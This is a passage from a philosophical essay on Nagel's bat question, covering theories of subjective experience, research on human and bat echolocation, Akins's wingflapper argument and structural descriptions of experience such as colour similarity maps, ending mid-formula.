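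If we take the concession seriously, Dretske has told us what the parasite picks out but not what its experience is like. A zoologist who discovers that a bat's sonar represents a moth as one metre away and moving left has learned something true and useful about how the moth seems to the bat. But the same description could fit a bat-like robot, so Nagel would want to know more.

Dretske's theory also has the odd consequence that two brains could be physically indistinguishable and yet only one have experiences, because functions come from history and only one brain had the right past. To find out how a moth seems to a bat, we would then have to study the bat's ancestors as well as the moth. That seems unlikely to be what people who wonder about sonar want to know.

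### Describing a world without believing in it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed heterophenomenology, a way of describing how things seem to someone while staying neutral about whether the person is right. Lloyd (2024) explains it in *What is it like to be a bot?* using Dennett's comparison with anthropology. An anthropologist can record everything a people say about a forest god, including its height and temper, without believing in the god or accusing anyone of lying.

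Suppose a woman with a migraine says that a shimmering zigzag is creeping across the wall. The researcher writes down that in her world there is a zigzag to the left of the window, without assuming that there is one on the wall or a picture of one in her head. He then tries to find out what happened in her brain to make her say this, and whether anything there resembles what she described.

Dennett thought that if scientists explained everything people say and believe about their experiences in this way, they would leave nothing out. Nagel would reply that the researcher would write the same description for an unfeeling robot as for the woman. Dennett denied that we can really conceive of a being exactly like us that has no experience. As with Lewis, the dispute depends on what the concept of experience contains. But both sides can use the method, because a description of how things are in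 the woman's world does not depend on who is right.

Dennett's method relied on what people say, so Lloyd adapts it for creatures that don't speak. He calls the world we can reconstruct from an animal's behaviour its "s-world", short for subjective world. Bats chase decoys as eagerly as they chase moths, so they are after something moth-like, or simply "bat prey", rather than moths exactly. If a bat swallowed a hallucinogen and began swooping at nothing, we might even be able to work out where it took the prey to be.

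Lloyd also infers that a bat's world contains no colour, because a moth's colour makes no difference to how the bat behaves. This doesn't follow, because a creature may still perceive something it ignores in one task, and bats have eyes as well as sonar. A man running for a bus may ignore its colour, and would run just as fast for a green one, but he still sees that it is red.

Lloyd denies that a thermostat has a world, because it responds only to the temperature right where it is. If someone holds a match under it, it won't respond when the room goes cold. Dretske's parasite might fail this test too, if it detects warmth only where it touches its host. So Lloyd and Dretske may disagree about whether there is a parasite's world to describe, even if they agree about everything the parasite does.

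Lloyd then tried the method on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI that newer models have since far surpassed. In exchanges he recorded in September 2023, GPT-4 stated the rule for sorting words by length, broke it, and made new mistakes after each correction. Lloyd took such errors as a sign that it had no continuous awareness of time and could not maintain a stable world. He concluded with "a firm maybe" on whether it is like anything to be such a system.

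### Do all these perspectives belong to one world?

Uexküll's animals all live in one meadow, each in its own bubble, and it seems that we could describe each animal's world and put the descriptions side by side. Nagel thought that something might still be missing even if we did this for every creature and somehow included the subjective character of all their experiences.

Nagel had raised the problem in a 1965 paper, nine years before his paper on the bat. He imagined describing the whole world without words such as "I" or "now". The description would include a man called Thomas Nagel and everything he thinks and feels, but it would seem to leave out what Nagel called "the fact that I am Thomas Nagel".

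In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel tried to say what the thought "I am Thomas Nagel" is about. Each of us can think of the world as having no centre, and of the person we happen to be as just one of its many inhabitants. Nagel calls the part of us that thinks this way the "objective self". It treats our own experiences like everyone else's, as events in the world that need explaining. When Nagel thinks with surprise "I am Thomas Nagel", he is thinking that the subject who has formed this centreless conception also views the world through one particular person. The objective self is an aspect of Nagel, and he believes that other people have one too, so he can explain his surprise without making himself the centre of the world.

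Several philosophers have made the stronger claim that a description of the world from no perspective omits first-personal facts. Hellie, whose work on the grammar of "what it is like" came up earlier, asks in "Against Egalitarianism" (2013) why, of all subjects, this is the one whose experiences are lived. He calls this the "vertiginous question". He thinks it isn't enough to answer that Hellie's experiences are lived from Hellie's perspective, because that answer treats all subjects alike, and from within his own life they don't seem alike.

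Caspar Hare holds that only one person's experiences have the property of being *present*. He compares this with the view that only one moment in time really is present. If he and his neighbour both have toothache, Hare says, "Mine is present and his is absent." He rejects the natural description, that each pain is present to the man who has it. He accepts that other people have pains, but he finds it amazing that sentient creatures came and went for millions of years and no experience was present until he was born.

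List (2023), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, shows what is at stake by setting out four claims that can't all be true:

- For every conscious subject, there are first-personal facts.
- There is more than one conscious subject.
- All the facts in any one world can hold together.
- There is only one world.

Suppose that List has a headache and his reader does not. Then *I have a headache* is a fact from List's standpoint, and *I do not have a headache* is a fact from his reader's. Both could not be facts from the same standpoint. We can avoid the conflict by describing both people in the third person, but then we are no longer stating first-personal facts.

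We have to give up at least one of the claims, though any three are consistent. According to List, Hare in effect gives up the claim that there are other conscious subjects, since he treats other people's experiences as absent. Kit Fine has described, but not endorsed, a view on which reality consists of fragments that don't fit together. List tentatively prefers to give up the claim that there is a single world, and in *The many-worlds theory of consciousness* (List, 2022) he gives each subject its own. If *w* contains all the facts that are the same from every standpoint, List's world is the pair (*w*, *p*₁) and his reader's is (*w*, *p*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their standpoints. Both worlds are real, but only one is present for each of them. He admits that this is counterintuitive.

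Most philosophers of mind deny that there are first-personal facts. They think that when the philosopher Christian List says "I have a headache", he states the same fact as someone who says "List has a headache". In *The first-personal argument against physicalism* (List, 2023), he replies that first-personal facts change with the standpoint while physical facts stay the same, so the physical facts can't determine the first-personal ones. If he is right, physicalism is false, and so are the usual forms of dualism, because they also describe a single world from no particular standpoint.

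His reply is less persuasive because it applies just as well to "here". Someone in Munich says "It is raining here", and someone in Cairo says "It is dry here". Whether each sentence is true depends on where it is said, but nobody concludes that Munich and Cairo are in different worlds. A complete weather report for every city would not tell a lost traveller whether to put up his umbrella, because he also needs to know which city he is in. That is important to him, but it isn't a fact about the weather that the report left out. Most philosophers can say the same about "I am Thomas Nagel".

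List thinks that first-personal facts about experience are much richer than facts about where one is. He notes that David Chalmers also calls the fact of who one is "thin" compared with the facts about consciousness. But much of this richness comes from the subjective character of experience, which, in Nagel's sense, many subjects can share. *Ontology Subjective Physicalism* (2019) argues that Jackson should have concluded from Mary's case that objective theories can't fully describe the world, not that physicalism is false. A physicalist who accepts this can agree that objective descriptions are incomplete without dividing the world among its subjects.

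The bat's case doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. Two bats hunting over the same pond may have sonar experiences with the same character. If a zoologist could grasp that character, she would have what Nagel was looking for in 1974, even though she is neither bat. A moth may also seem one way to a bat and another way to an owl, and both can be facts about one world, just as it can be wet in Munich and dry in Cairo. The zoologist's difficulty is that she has no way to say how the moth seems to the bat.

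## What research on echolocation shows

A zoologist trying to imagine a bat's sonar could start with people, since Nagel thought it might help to know what using echoes is like for blind people. Sighted people can use echoes too. If you close your eyes and walk slowly towards a wall, repeating "hello", your voice will probably sound different as you get close, and you may well stop a few inches short.

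In *How Well Do We Know Our Own Conscious Experience*, Schwitzgebel and Gordon (2000) argued that ordinary sighted people echolocate, that there is something it is like to do so, and that people are often badly mistaken about this part of their experience. Their later chapter, *Human Echolocation*, develops the argument and recommends the walk towards the wall and several other tests.

### Hearing a silent wall

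Experiments on human echolocation go back to the 1940s. In a 1944 experiment that Schwitzgebel and Gordon describe, Michael Supa and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to walk towards a large board, signalling when they first noticed it and again when they thought they were as close as they could get without touching it. The blind participants noticed the board from several feet away and stopped within a few inches of it. The sighted participants did about as well after roughly thirty trials. The researchers then made it harder to hear by having people walk in socks, then with stopped ears, and finally with noise playing in their ears. With the noise on, everybody walked into the board every time.

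Later experimenters found that blindfolded sighted people can roughly judge their distance from a wall. They can also tell a circle from a triangle or a square more often than by chance, though not reliably, when the shape is 25 centimetres from the face. Nobody knows exactly how they do it. They may use the delay of the echo, changes in loudness, pitch or timbre, or the way low-frequency sound builds up near a wall.

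Schwitzgebel and Gordon think that echoes also contribute to our sense of our surroundings in daily life. They have no systematic research to cite for this, so they rely on introspection and examples. One example is a practice room for musicians that can imitate the acoustics of a concert hall. People who walk in tend to glance up, as if to see whether the ceiling is unusually high, which suggests that they notice the echoes.

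Yet most people deny that they can hear silent objects, and even people who depend on echoes have been wrong about how they detect obstacles. One of the two blind participants in Supa's experiment was sure that he felt obstacles on his forehead and that sounds only distracted him. He changed his mind after a long series of trials and several collisions. This impression was so common among blind people that researchers used to call the ability "facial vision". But people avoid obstacles very well with their face covered by a cloth and their ears uncovered, and badly with their ears plugged.

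This man was wrong about how he detected obstacles, but he may have correctly described what it felt like. In 2000, Schwitzgebel and Gordon thought it unlikely that anyone experiences echoes as pressure on the face. By the time of the chapter they were less sure, because Gordon had come to think that he sometimes feels such pressure himself. A 1986 study had also found that many people still report it even when they know they are using echoes. Schwitzgebel and Gordon still think the experience is usually auditory as well, and that people who deny this are mistaken about their own experience.

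One might object that people already know this experience well under another name, since everyone knows that singing in the shower sounds different from singing in a field. Schwitzgebel and Gordon partly agree, but they point out that people are surprised to find that they can hear a hand in front of the face. By contrast, someone who has never heard the word "timbre" isn't surprised that flutes and trumpets sound different.

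Nagel wrote that bat sonar "is not similar in its operation to any sense that we ...". These experiments show that he was wrong about how it operates, since people also detect silent objects by reflected sound, though far less precisely. Nagel also hoped to learn from people who know what echolocation is like, but the experiments give us reason to be cautious about their reports, because some of them could not even say whether it involves the ears.

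### Ten weeks of clicking

Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (2021), in *Human click-based echolocation*, trained 12 blind and 14 sighted people, aged 21 to 79, to echolocate with mouth clicks. None had used clicks regularly before. Each attended 20 sessions of two to three hours over ten weeks. Anyone with some sight wore a blindfold for the laboratory tests.

In one test, participants stood in front of two discs, one above the other, and said which was larger. They first guessed in silence, and these guesses were no better than chance throughout the ten weeks. When they clicked, their average score rose from 54 to 79 per cent, although the researchers moved people further from the discs as they improved. In another test, they said which of four ways a long board was turned, and their score rose from 38 to 69 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

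Participants also explored virtual mazes, using a keyboard to move and headphones to hear the echoes a click would produce at each point. Over the first fourteen sessions, the average time to finish a maze fell from 119 seconds to 48. In the last two sessions, they did about as well in mirror-image mazes they had never tried, so they had not simply memorised which keys to press.

The researchers gave the same tests to a few blind people who had echolocated daily for more than ten years. These experts were still better at comparing discs, getting 91 per cent correct, but the trainees did about as well as them in the mazes and with the board. Blindness gave the trainees no advantage. If anything, the sighted group did better, perhaps because they were younger. The improvement seems to be specific to echoes, since Thaler and Norman (2021) found in *No effect of 10-week training in click-based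 echolocation on auditory localization* that the blind trainees had not improved at locating ordinary sounds.

The trainees got feedback that nobody gets when imagining sonar. In the disc test, an experimenter told them after every trial where the larger disc had been. On walks outside the laboratory, they could reach out with a hand or a cane to touch what they thought they had heard. Kind's advice to practise is much easier to follow with such feedback. The trainees were also acquiring new experiences from which to scaffold.

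Three months later, all twelve blind trainees said they got around better, and ten said they were more independent. One man used to bang his head on a kitchen cupboard door whenever somebody left it open. "Now I use the click and I can just hear it," he said. Another trainee still found people hard to detect. Because Norman and colleagues didn't train a comparison group in some other skill, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from echolocation and how much from the satisfaction of learning something difficult. The researchers also asked how useful the training was, not what echolocating is like, so a remark such as "I can just hear it" is at most weak evidence about the experience.

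A sighted zoologist could take the same course. She might begin it knowing that some people detect doors by echoes, but with only a schematic conception of what that is like, and by the end she would know from her own experience. Whether she would then also have a rough conception of what sonar is like for a bat depends on how similar the two experiences are.

### Is it a kind of hearing?

Allen-Hermanson (2015), in *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*, thinks that bat and human echolocation are alike in the most important respect, because both are "really just a form of audition". Expert human echolocators have auditory experiences, though rather odd ones, so he concludes that the character of bat sonar may be accessible to us.

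McGinn, in *Dolphin Phenomenology*, suggests that an echolocating dolphin's experience might be auditory, visual, or of some new kind. One could try to decide between these by looking at which parts of the brain respond to echoes. Norman, Hartley and Thaler (2024), in *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults*, scanned the 26 trainees before and after the ten weeks. In the scanner, they heard clicks with the echoes of a route through a maze, the same sounds in a jumbled order, and clicks with no echoes.

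After training, the primary visual cortex, which normally handles signals from the eyes, responded more strongly to clicks with echoes than to clicks without them. Before training, its responses to the two had not differed. The change was similar in blind and sighted people. The right primary auditory cortex also responded more strongly than before, but to sounds in general rather than echoes in particular. This fits the earlier finding by Thaler, Arnott and Goodale (2011), in *Neural Correlates of Natural Human Echolocation*, that echoes increased activity in the visual cortex of two blind experts but made no difference in their auditory cortex.

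The effect of the training was small. On the left side of the brain, only 15 of the 26 people showed the increase in visual cortex, and people with a larger increase had not improved more at echolocation. Even a large effect would not show that echolocating is like seeing. Norman and colleagues suggest that this part of the cortex may help locate things, whichever sense supplies the information. If so, it could help someone hear where a wall is.

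The scans therefore neither refute nor confirm Allen-Hermanson's view. Nor can he rely entirely on what echolocators report, given the history of facial vision. He could point out that echolocation uses ears and sound, which is a good reason to call it hearing. But that classifies echolocation by its organ and stimulus, and the question was about its character. It also isn't obvious that we should classify other animals' senses the way we classify our own. Keeley (2013), in *Nonhuman Animal Senses*, treats this as a question to settle before deciding which senses they have.

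James Simmons, a neuroscientist who has studied bat sonar since 1965, offers evidence that bats use "intrinsically auditory representations". The timing of a bat's nerve responses to a call and its echo directly affects what the bat perceives, and its brain does not seem to fully convert this timing into a spatial display like those of vision. If he is right, a zoologist who wants to imagine sonar would do better to start from her own clicks than from a dim black-and-white picture of a moth.

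Even so, "hearing" covers a wide range of experiences. A man who had heard only thunder would know what hearing is like but have a poor idea of how a violin sounds. Most echolocating bats call at frequencies between 25 and 150 kilohertz, while people hear nothing above about 20. According to a 2020 review, *Adaptive Echolocation and Flight Behaviors in Bats Can Inspire Technology Innovations*, some calls last only half a millisecond, and bats can tell the horizontal direction of an object to within about one and a half degrees. Perhaps a bat's experience is like ours with higher pitches and finer detail, in which case we might get some way towards imagining it by extrapolating from our own. But hearing this precise might also have a dimension that ours lacks, and we can't tell which is true just from calling it hearing.

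### Distance in milliseconds

We know much more about the information in an echo. At 343 metres per second, sound takes 2 ÷ 343 seconds, or about 5.8 milliseconds, to reach a moth one metre away and return. If the moth is two metres away, it takes twice as long. If *c* is the speed of sound and *t* is the delay, the distance is *ct*/2.

Something in the bat's brain therefore has to reflect the speed of sound, or the bat would snap at the wrong place. That speed changes with the weather and can differ by almost 10 per cent between midsummer and winter, according to Tel Aviv University's *Time Flies and So Do Bats* (2021). One might expect each bat to learn the speed from experience, as we learn how far to reach for a cup.

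Amichai and Yovel (2021), in *Echolocating bats rely on an innate speed-of-sound reference*, tested this by adding helium to the air, which makes sound travel faster. If sound travelled 15 per cent faster, the echo from one metre away would return after about 5.1 milliseconds. A bat that still relied on the ordinary speed of sound would act as if the moth were 87 centimetres away.

Amichai and Yovel raised six newborn bat pups in ordinary air and five in air mixed with helium, ScienceAlert reports. If pups learn the speed of sound, those raised with helium should have judged distances correctly in it. But according to Massive Science, both groups behaved in the helium mixture as though a target 1.3 metres away were closer than it was, and they landed short of it. Adult bats made the same mistake and never adjusted. The researchers concluded that bats are born with a fixed reference for the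 speed of sound. Yovel suggests that this saves time, because a young bat has to learn to fly soon after birth.

Amichai and Yovel also took their results as a sign that bats register how long an echo takes without ever converting the delay into a distance. As Tel Aviv University puts it, a bat perceives an insect as nine milliseconds away, not one and a half metres away. Yovel grants that this may sound like a semantic difference, but thinks it means that bats perceive space in a fundamentally different way from people, at least when they use sonar.

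The experiment shows that bats can't change their reference for the speed of sound, but it only weakly supports the second conclusion, that they don't convert echo time into distance. An electronic tape measure that times an echo and multiplies by a speed fixed at the factory does convert time into distance, yet in helium its readings would be too short, no matter how long it was used. A bat whose brain did the same would also land short every time.

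Even if bats do encode distance as time, they might not perceive objects as being some amount of time away. When someone claps to your left, the sound reaches your left ear a fraction of a millisecond before your right, and your brain uses the difference to work out the direction. You hear a clap on the left without noticing the delay. Similarly, a bat might experience a delay of 5.8 milliseconds as nearness, or as something we have no word for.

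### The wingflapper

All this assumes that the bat perceives a moth, whether it perceives the moth's distance in metres or in milliseconds. The philosopher Kathleen Akins doubted this in *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?* (1993), a reply to Nagel. She used what neuroscientists knew about bat brains to argue that bats may have no point of view at all.

Akins doubted the common idea that sonar is a sort of vision with sound, which gives the bat a three-dimensional picture of trees and insects. Allen-Hermanson quotes her as saying that what the bat hears is probably "not even what we see, minus little bits and pieces". She told a story about a "wingflapper" to explain what might take the place of such a picture.

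The wingflapper is an imaginary pilot inside the bat's head. It has no window, only a panel of dials that show a target's distance, direction and speed, and whether it is good to eat. The pilot reads the dials and works the wings. The dials stand for real areas of the bat's auditory cortex, which specialise in these different kinds of information.

Akins then argues that the pilot has very little to do. If one dial shows something large looming ahead, the pilot turns sharply upwards. If another shows the prey drifting left, the pilot steers left. A few simple rules could connect the dials directly to the wings, without a pilot. Nothing in the bat would have to combine the readings into a representation of a moth. The story is meant to show, in her words, "how little intermediary processing is required".

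Akins supported this with what was known about hunting bats. A hunt follows a set routine in which the bat searches, approaches and attacks, calling differently at each stage. Akins argued that the bat drops information it no longer needs. During the attack, it knows the distance to its prey very precisely but probably little else. Many neurons in its auditory cortex respond only to narrow features of an echo. She concluded that the bat's sonar probably gives it no experience "of a world of objects and properties".

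Akins meant something more demanding by a "point of view" than Nagel did. She drew on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's account of what it takes to think of the world as containing objects. A creature has to distinguish itself from its surroundings, keep track of a thing it can't currently perceive, and tell the moth it was chasing from an identical one. Nagel doesn't require these abilities, because for him a point of view depends only on the kinds of experience a creature can have.

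Akins was more cautious than some of her admirers. She wrote that bats "are not genuinely boring", because they adapt their behaviour, live in complex caves and can find their own young in a crowded roost. She was disappointed at how little she had learned about the bat's subjective state, and said she could not take a stand on whether it is like anything to be a bat.

Allen-Hermanson sets out her argument in two premises:

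1. Simple control rules explain a bat's behaviour better than complex representations of objects do.
2. If that is so, the bat is probably not conscious.

### How simple are the controls?

Allen-Hermanson mainly objects to the claim that simple rules are enough. He accepts that single neurons in the bat's auditory cortex respond to narrow features, but so do many human neurons. Some cells in the human visual system respond only to edges or to lines at a certain angle, and we still see tables. The brain can combine simple signals later.

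He also doubts that a bat forgets what it heard a moment ago. A hunt takes about half a second from detection to capture, so there isn't much to remember. And when a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat continues the attack or returns to the approach, as though it still knew the moth was nearby, rather than starting the hunt over as a snake does.

The long-fingered bat takes insects from the surface of a pond with short, shallow dips. *Insight on how fishing bats discern prey* reports experiments in which the prey vanished under the water during an attack. The bats then made longer and deeper dips, and the earlier the prey disappeared, the longer the dip. Dragging its feet through the water uses a lot of the bat's energy, so the researchers argue that it must assume the prey is still there, below the surface.

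Akins could reply, perhaps correctly, that the bat needs only one more rule, which is to lengthen the dip when the echo stops. But to follow that rule, the bat would have to use information about something it no longer detects, and Akins had argued that bats have no use for such information. The experiment meets only part of Strawson's standard, because it doesn't show that a bat could tell one fish from another just like it.

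Newer studies also suggest that bats adapt with experience rather than follow a fixed routine. *Adaptive learning and recall of motor-sensory sequences in adult echolocating bats* describes five adult bats that adapted to a new environment over a long period and learned to plan their sensing before they began an approach. *Analysis of echolocation behavior of bats in "echo space" using acoustic simulation* reconstructs the echoes that reached seven horseshoe bats as they flew between obstacles. The bats chose their paths based on earlier echoes and used echoes more efficiently as they got to know the course.

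The best evidence that bats do more than follow simple rules comes from navigation. A bat's sonar reaches only about 10 metres, yet according to Tel Aviv University's *Eyes Wide Shut*, bats can find their way over long distances by sound alone. A bat a kilometre from home can't hear echoes from it, so it has to recognise places by how they sound and use what it remembers about them to decide where to fly next. It may have learned a chain of responses, such as turning left at a certain hedge, rather than anything like a map. Even then, it must have stored much more information than its current echoes provide.

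The helium experiment is the best recent evidence for Akins's view. The bats landed short of their target day after day and never corrected the mistake, just as we would expect if a signal controlled their wings directly, without their perceiving the target. But human perception also has parts that experience can't change. A straight stick looks bent in water however often we have pulled one out, yet we still perceive the stick. Bats may likewise perceive a target even though they keep misjudging its distance.

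Allen-Hermanson adds that Akins considered only sonar. Bats also see, and much better than researchers once thought. Some early experiments may have made their sight seem worse than it is because ordinary room lighting dazzled them. In dim light, little brown bats with partly blocked ears can use sight to avoid strings two millimetres thick, and other bats seem to use trees, fences and rocks as landmarks. So a bat might have a view of a world of objects by sight even if its sonar gave it none.

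This evidence makes the claim about simple rules implausible for bats in general. The claim may still be true of the last fraction of a second before a bat catches a moth, when there is hardly time for anything more complex. People usually imagine this moment when they wonder what sonar is like.

### Experience without objects

Allen-Hermanson finds it plausible that if simple rules did control the attack, the bat would have no experience of it. He relies on the theory that we are conscious of information when the brain makes it widely available for thought and action. A dial that only moves a wing would not meet this condition. But neuroscientists did not discover this theory by studying bats. Allen-Hermanson himself complains that Akins sets out to be guided by science and then relies on Strawson, who reasoned without doing empirical research.

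Ordinary examples also suggest that a creature can have experiences when it acts by reflex or perceives no objects. Donald Griffin pointed out that people sneeze by reflex and still feel themselves do it. A woman with ringing in her ears doesn't perceive any object through the ringing, and she can't re-identify it as a particular ring, but she would say there is something it is like to have it. Akins argued that without objects there is nothing "for the bat to perceive in a certain bat-like way". This shows at most that moths don't seem any way to the bat, though the echoes still might.

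If Akins is right about sonar, we should change the question rather than give it up. We could ask what it is like for the bat when the echo comes back, but it would be a mistake to ask how the moth seems to the bat.

Conversely, bats might represent moths well but have no experience of doing so, as in blindsight. Allen-Hermanson doubts this of an animal that is otherwise conscious, but he can't rule it out. The experiments can't either, because the researchers could only record how bats call, fly and land, and an unconscious sonar system that used the same information might produce the same flight.

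Evidence that bats form complex representations therefore does less to show that they are conscious than Allen-Hermanson's argument suggests. It removes Akins's reason for doubting that bats are conscious, but it supports the claim that they are conscious only if Allen-Hermanson's theory of consciousness is correct. He notes that a robot with satellite navigation can also find its way. Most of us would still believe that bats have experiences because, as Nagel said, they are mammals like us.

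### Two moths that sound equally far away

Akins hoped that we could still learn something from neuroscience about the character of an animal's experience, if it has any. If researchers find that an animal can't detect a difference, they can conclude that the difference plays no part in its experience. Monkeys don't detect infrared light, for example, so nothing looks infrared to them. A difference that an animal does detect may correspond to a difference in how things seem to it. Some bats choose their prey by how fast it beats its wings, so a fast wingbeat may well seem different to them from a slow one.

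In a later paper, "A Bat Without Qualities" (1996), she argued that we can't separate the feel of an experience from what it represents. If we try to imagine how a messy office looks without anything the experience tells us about the office, including the shapes and colours of the papers, we have nothing left to imagine. Allen-Hermanson agrees that the two always come together, but he denies that this would let us work out the feel from what the experience represents.

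The helium experiment allows a fairly exact inference of the kind Akins had in mind. An echo takes 5.8 milliseconds to return from a moth one metre away in ordinary air, or from a moth 1.15 metres away in a helium mixture where sound travels 15 per cent faster. Since bats never adjust to the mixture, we can predict that a bat will treat these two moths as equally distant. If its sonar is conscious, they probably also seem equally distant to it, and a third moth whose echo takes 11.7 milliseconds probably seems further away.

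A Martian, or a person who had never heard a sound, could follow this reasoning and learn which of the bat's experiences are alike, which differ, and perhaps by how much. That would describe how things are for the bat, though only their structure. The zoologist who has taken the ten-week course can also guess that nearness sounds to the bat a little like a wall sounds to her when she clicks at it, but nobody has yet found a measurement that would show whether she is right.

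## Describing an experience to those who cannot have it

At the end of his 1974 paper, Nagel proposed looking for more descriptions of experience that would make sense even to beings who could never have the experience described. For example, we can understand without using imagination that two moths probably seem equally distant to a bat. Nagel suggested setting aside the relation between mind and brain for a time and trying to understand experience more objectively "in its own right". This would take new concepts and a new method, which he called an objective phenomenology. Phenomenology here means the description of what experiences are like.

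### Explaining sight to a person blind from birth

Nagel thought we would need this method to describe bat sonar, but that we could start with people, for example by developing concepts to explain to a person blind from birth what it is like to see. He expected us to reach "a blank wall eventually", but only after saying much more than we can now, and much more precisely.

Nagel thought anyone who had both heard a trumpet and seen red would realise that comparisons between the senses, such as "Red is like the sound of a trumpet", are of little use. He doesn't say why, but a blind man could learn little from this one. He may gather that red is bold or startling, but not how red differs from orange, or whether pink is more like a distant trumpet or a flute. Two sighted people would probably give him different answers.

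Suppose a man blind from birth learns that one can go from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple in small steps and end up back at red. He can compare this with loudness, where small steps from soft to loud never lead back to soft. He still has no idea how red looks, but he has learned a definite fact about colours and understands it completely. Nagel suggested that "structural features of perception" might be easier to describe objectively, though something would be left out.

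He also thought such concepts could teach us about our own experience, because we use familiar words so easily that we seldom examine what they describe. Most sighted people, for example, have never asked how many independent ways a colour can vary.

Richard Kenneth Atkins tried to rescue the trumpet comparison in *Toward an objective phenomenological vocabulary* (2013), using terms from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. He distinguishes the vividness of an experience from the intensity of a quality. A woman absorbed in a book may barely notice a loud trumpet next door, so her experience is faint although the sound is intense. He then looks for other structural similarities between seeing scarlet and hearing a trumpet's blare, and suggests that these distinctions could help describe what it is like to be a bat. This improves the comparison, because the blind man can now ask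 in what respect the two are alike. But many other experiences, such as smelling ammonia, are also vivid and intense, so he would need to know much more to tell scarlet from those.

### Facts that any subject could understand

The philosopher Andrew Lee developed Nagel's remark about structure into an argument in "Objective Phenomenology". He calls a fact objective if a subject could understand it from any point of view, whatever kinds of experience that subject can have. The theory of relativity counts as objective even though a dog will never understand it, because the dog lacks the intelligence rather than a necessary sense. We can also understand a fact without finding out whether it is true. For example, we understand what it would be for the universe to contain a prime number of electrons, though perhaps nobody could ever check.

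Structural facts about experience concern how experiences are related or organised, whatever their qualities. For instance, one experience may be part of another, or twice as strong as another along some dimension. "Red looks more like orange than like green" is not purely structural, because it includes concepts of particular colours. A purely structural version would be "There are three experiences, and the first is more like the second than like the third."

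Lee's argument runs as follows:

1. To understand a structural fact about experience, a subject needs only the concept of experience and some structural concepts, such as *part*, *number* and *dimension*.
2. Any subject could form the concept of experience, because every subject has some experience to form it from.
3. Any subject could form structural concepts, because mathematics and physics depend on them, and these are our clearest examples of objective knowledge.
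4. So any subject could understand structural facts about experience.

"Could" means only that a subject's senses would not prevent it. Premise 2 would be false if it were about the concept of pain, because a creature that felt no pain would have no experience to form that concept from. The concept of experience avoids this problem because it is so general that every subject has an example of it.

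Someone might object to premise 3 that to understand a structure, a subject must first have an experience with that structure. Lee replies that people understand imaginary numbers and spaces with a trillion dimensions, although human experience may contain nothing of the kind. Someone might also object that experiences have a special kind of structure that physical things can't share. But we can ask whether our experience of time is continuous, as time itself may be, and this question makes sense only if the same concept of continuity applies to both.

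Lee uses an imagined alien species to illustrate how much we could learn about experiences unfamiliar to us. The aliens have two such kinds of experience. One has exactly the structure of human colour experience, which varies in three independent ways: hue, brightness and saturation (how far a colour is from grey). The other varies in seven independent ways, and its space of possible experiences is symmetrical and has no limits, while the space of human colours is lopsided and bounded. We would have no idea of the qualities of either kind, but we could still know how each is structured.

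### Is structure part of what an experience is like?

A description that leaves out every quality seems to leave out what the experience is like, so one might object that Lee has changed the subject. Lee replies that we can discover structural facts by introspection, as we do when we notice that red resembles orange, and that anyone with a complete description of an experience would know its structure. He adds that much of what physicists discover also concerns structure, and nobody concludes that they have discovered no physical facts.

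His best reply is that a list of qualities would be incomplete too. If someone tells a woman that a flag looks red, white and blue, she doesn't yet know what seeing it is like, because she doesn't know how the colours are arranged. A full account has to include both the qualities and their arrangement, so the arrangement is part of what seeing the flag is like.

Lee also considers the charge that his conclusion is trivial. He defines objectivity in terms of what subjects with experiences could understand, so it may be unsurprising that some facts about experience count as objective. He answers that many such facts, including how red looks, fail the test. Others may complain that the facts that pass are too thin to matter, but structural facts can be very specific. We usually have to describe qualities more vaguely to reach a wider audience, since more creatures could understand "an unpleasant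 taste" than "a taste of burnt coffee". But an alien could understand a detailed structural description that fits human colour experience and almost nothing else. This is a good answer on Nagel's terms, because he asked only for a partial description.

Such facts can be hard to discover even if we can understand them. Lee imagines that we know everything physical about a creature, and also know that it is conscious. On one hypothesis, its experiences vary along a single dimension and have no parts. On another, they vary along ten dimensions and have many parts. Our knowledge might make one hypothesis more plausible, but neither would follow from it. So there is an explanatory gap between physical facts and structural facts about experience, just as there is between physical facts and the look of red. Nagel guessed that the aspects of experience we can describe objectively might also be easier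 to explain physically. If Lee is right, we would still need a further principle to connect those aspects with the brain. The inference about the moths, for example, depended on Akins's principle about differences an animal can't detect. That principle is plausible, but nobody has established it by studying bats.

Lee suspects that researchers will need much the same methods to investigate structure as to investigate quality. Structure has one practical advantage, at least with people. Almost anyone can rate how similar red looks to orange, even though nobody can put the look of red itself into a number.

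### Mapping colours by similarity

Psychologists use such ratings to build quality spaces, which are maps of experiences. Colours that people find more similar lie closer together on the map. Researchers have made similar maps for pitch, taste and smell. As *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) points out, a quality space need not follow the layout of the physical stimuli. The wavelengths of visible light lie along a line from short to long, yet people judge the violet at one end to be fairly like the red at the other, and the hues form a ring. The whole colour space looks like a lopsided cone, a shape that no one could work out from the physics of light without studying people.

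Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, investigated whether different people's maps have the same shape. They recruited participants online and analysed the ratings of 426 people with typical colour vision. They also recruited 548 people who said they were colour-blind, and kept 257 after checking their attention and colour vision. Most of these probably had some form of red–green colour blindness.

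In each trial, two coloured discs appeared for a quarter of a second, and the participant then rated how different they looked on an eight-step scale. The experiment used 93 colours, which make 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself. Nobody rated more than 162 of these pairs. Kawakita and colleagues therefore pooled 9,600 ratings from each random group of 128 people, and placed the 93 colours in a space so that the distances between them fitted the group's ratings as well as possible.

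### Matching colours without labels

Researchers usually compare two such maps by assuming that red on one corresponds to red on the other, and then checking whether the distances agree. But we shouldn't assume this if we are asking whether a red tomato looks the same to two people. Kawakita and colleagues removed the names of the colours and had a computer look for the best match using only the distances. Similarly, if two maps of a country show its towns as unnamed dots, we can still match the dots if the towns are scattered irregularly enough.

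The technique, Gromov–Wasserstein alignment, involves looking for the match that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² *Γ*ᵢₖ *Γ*ⱼₗ, added up over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*

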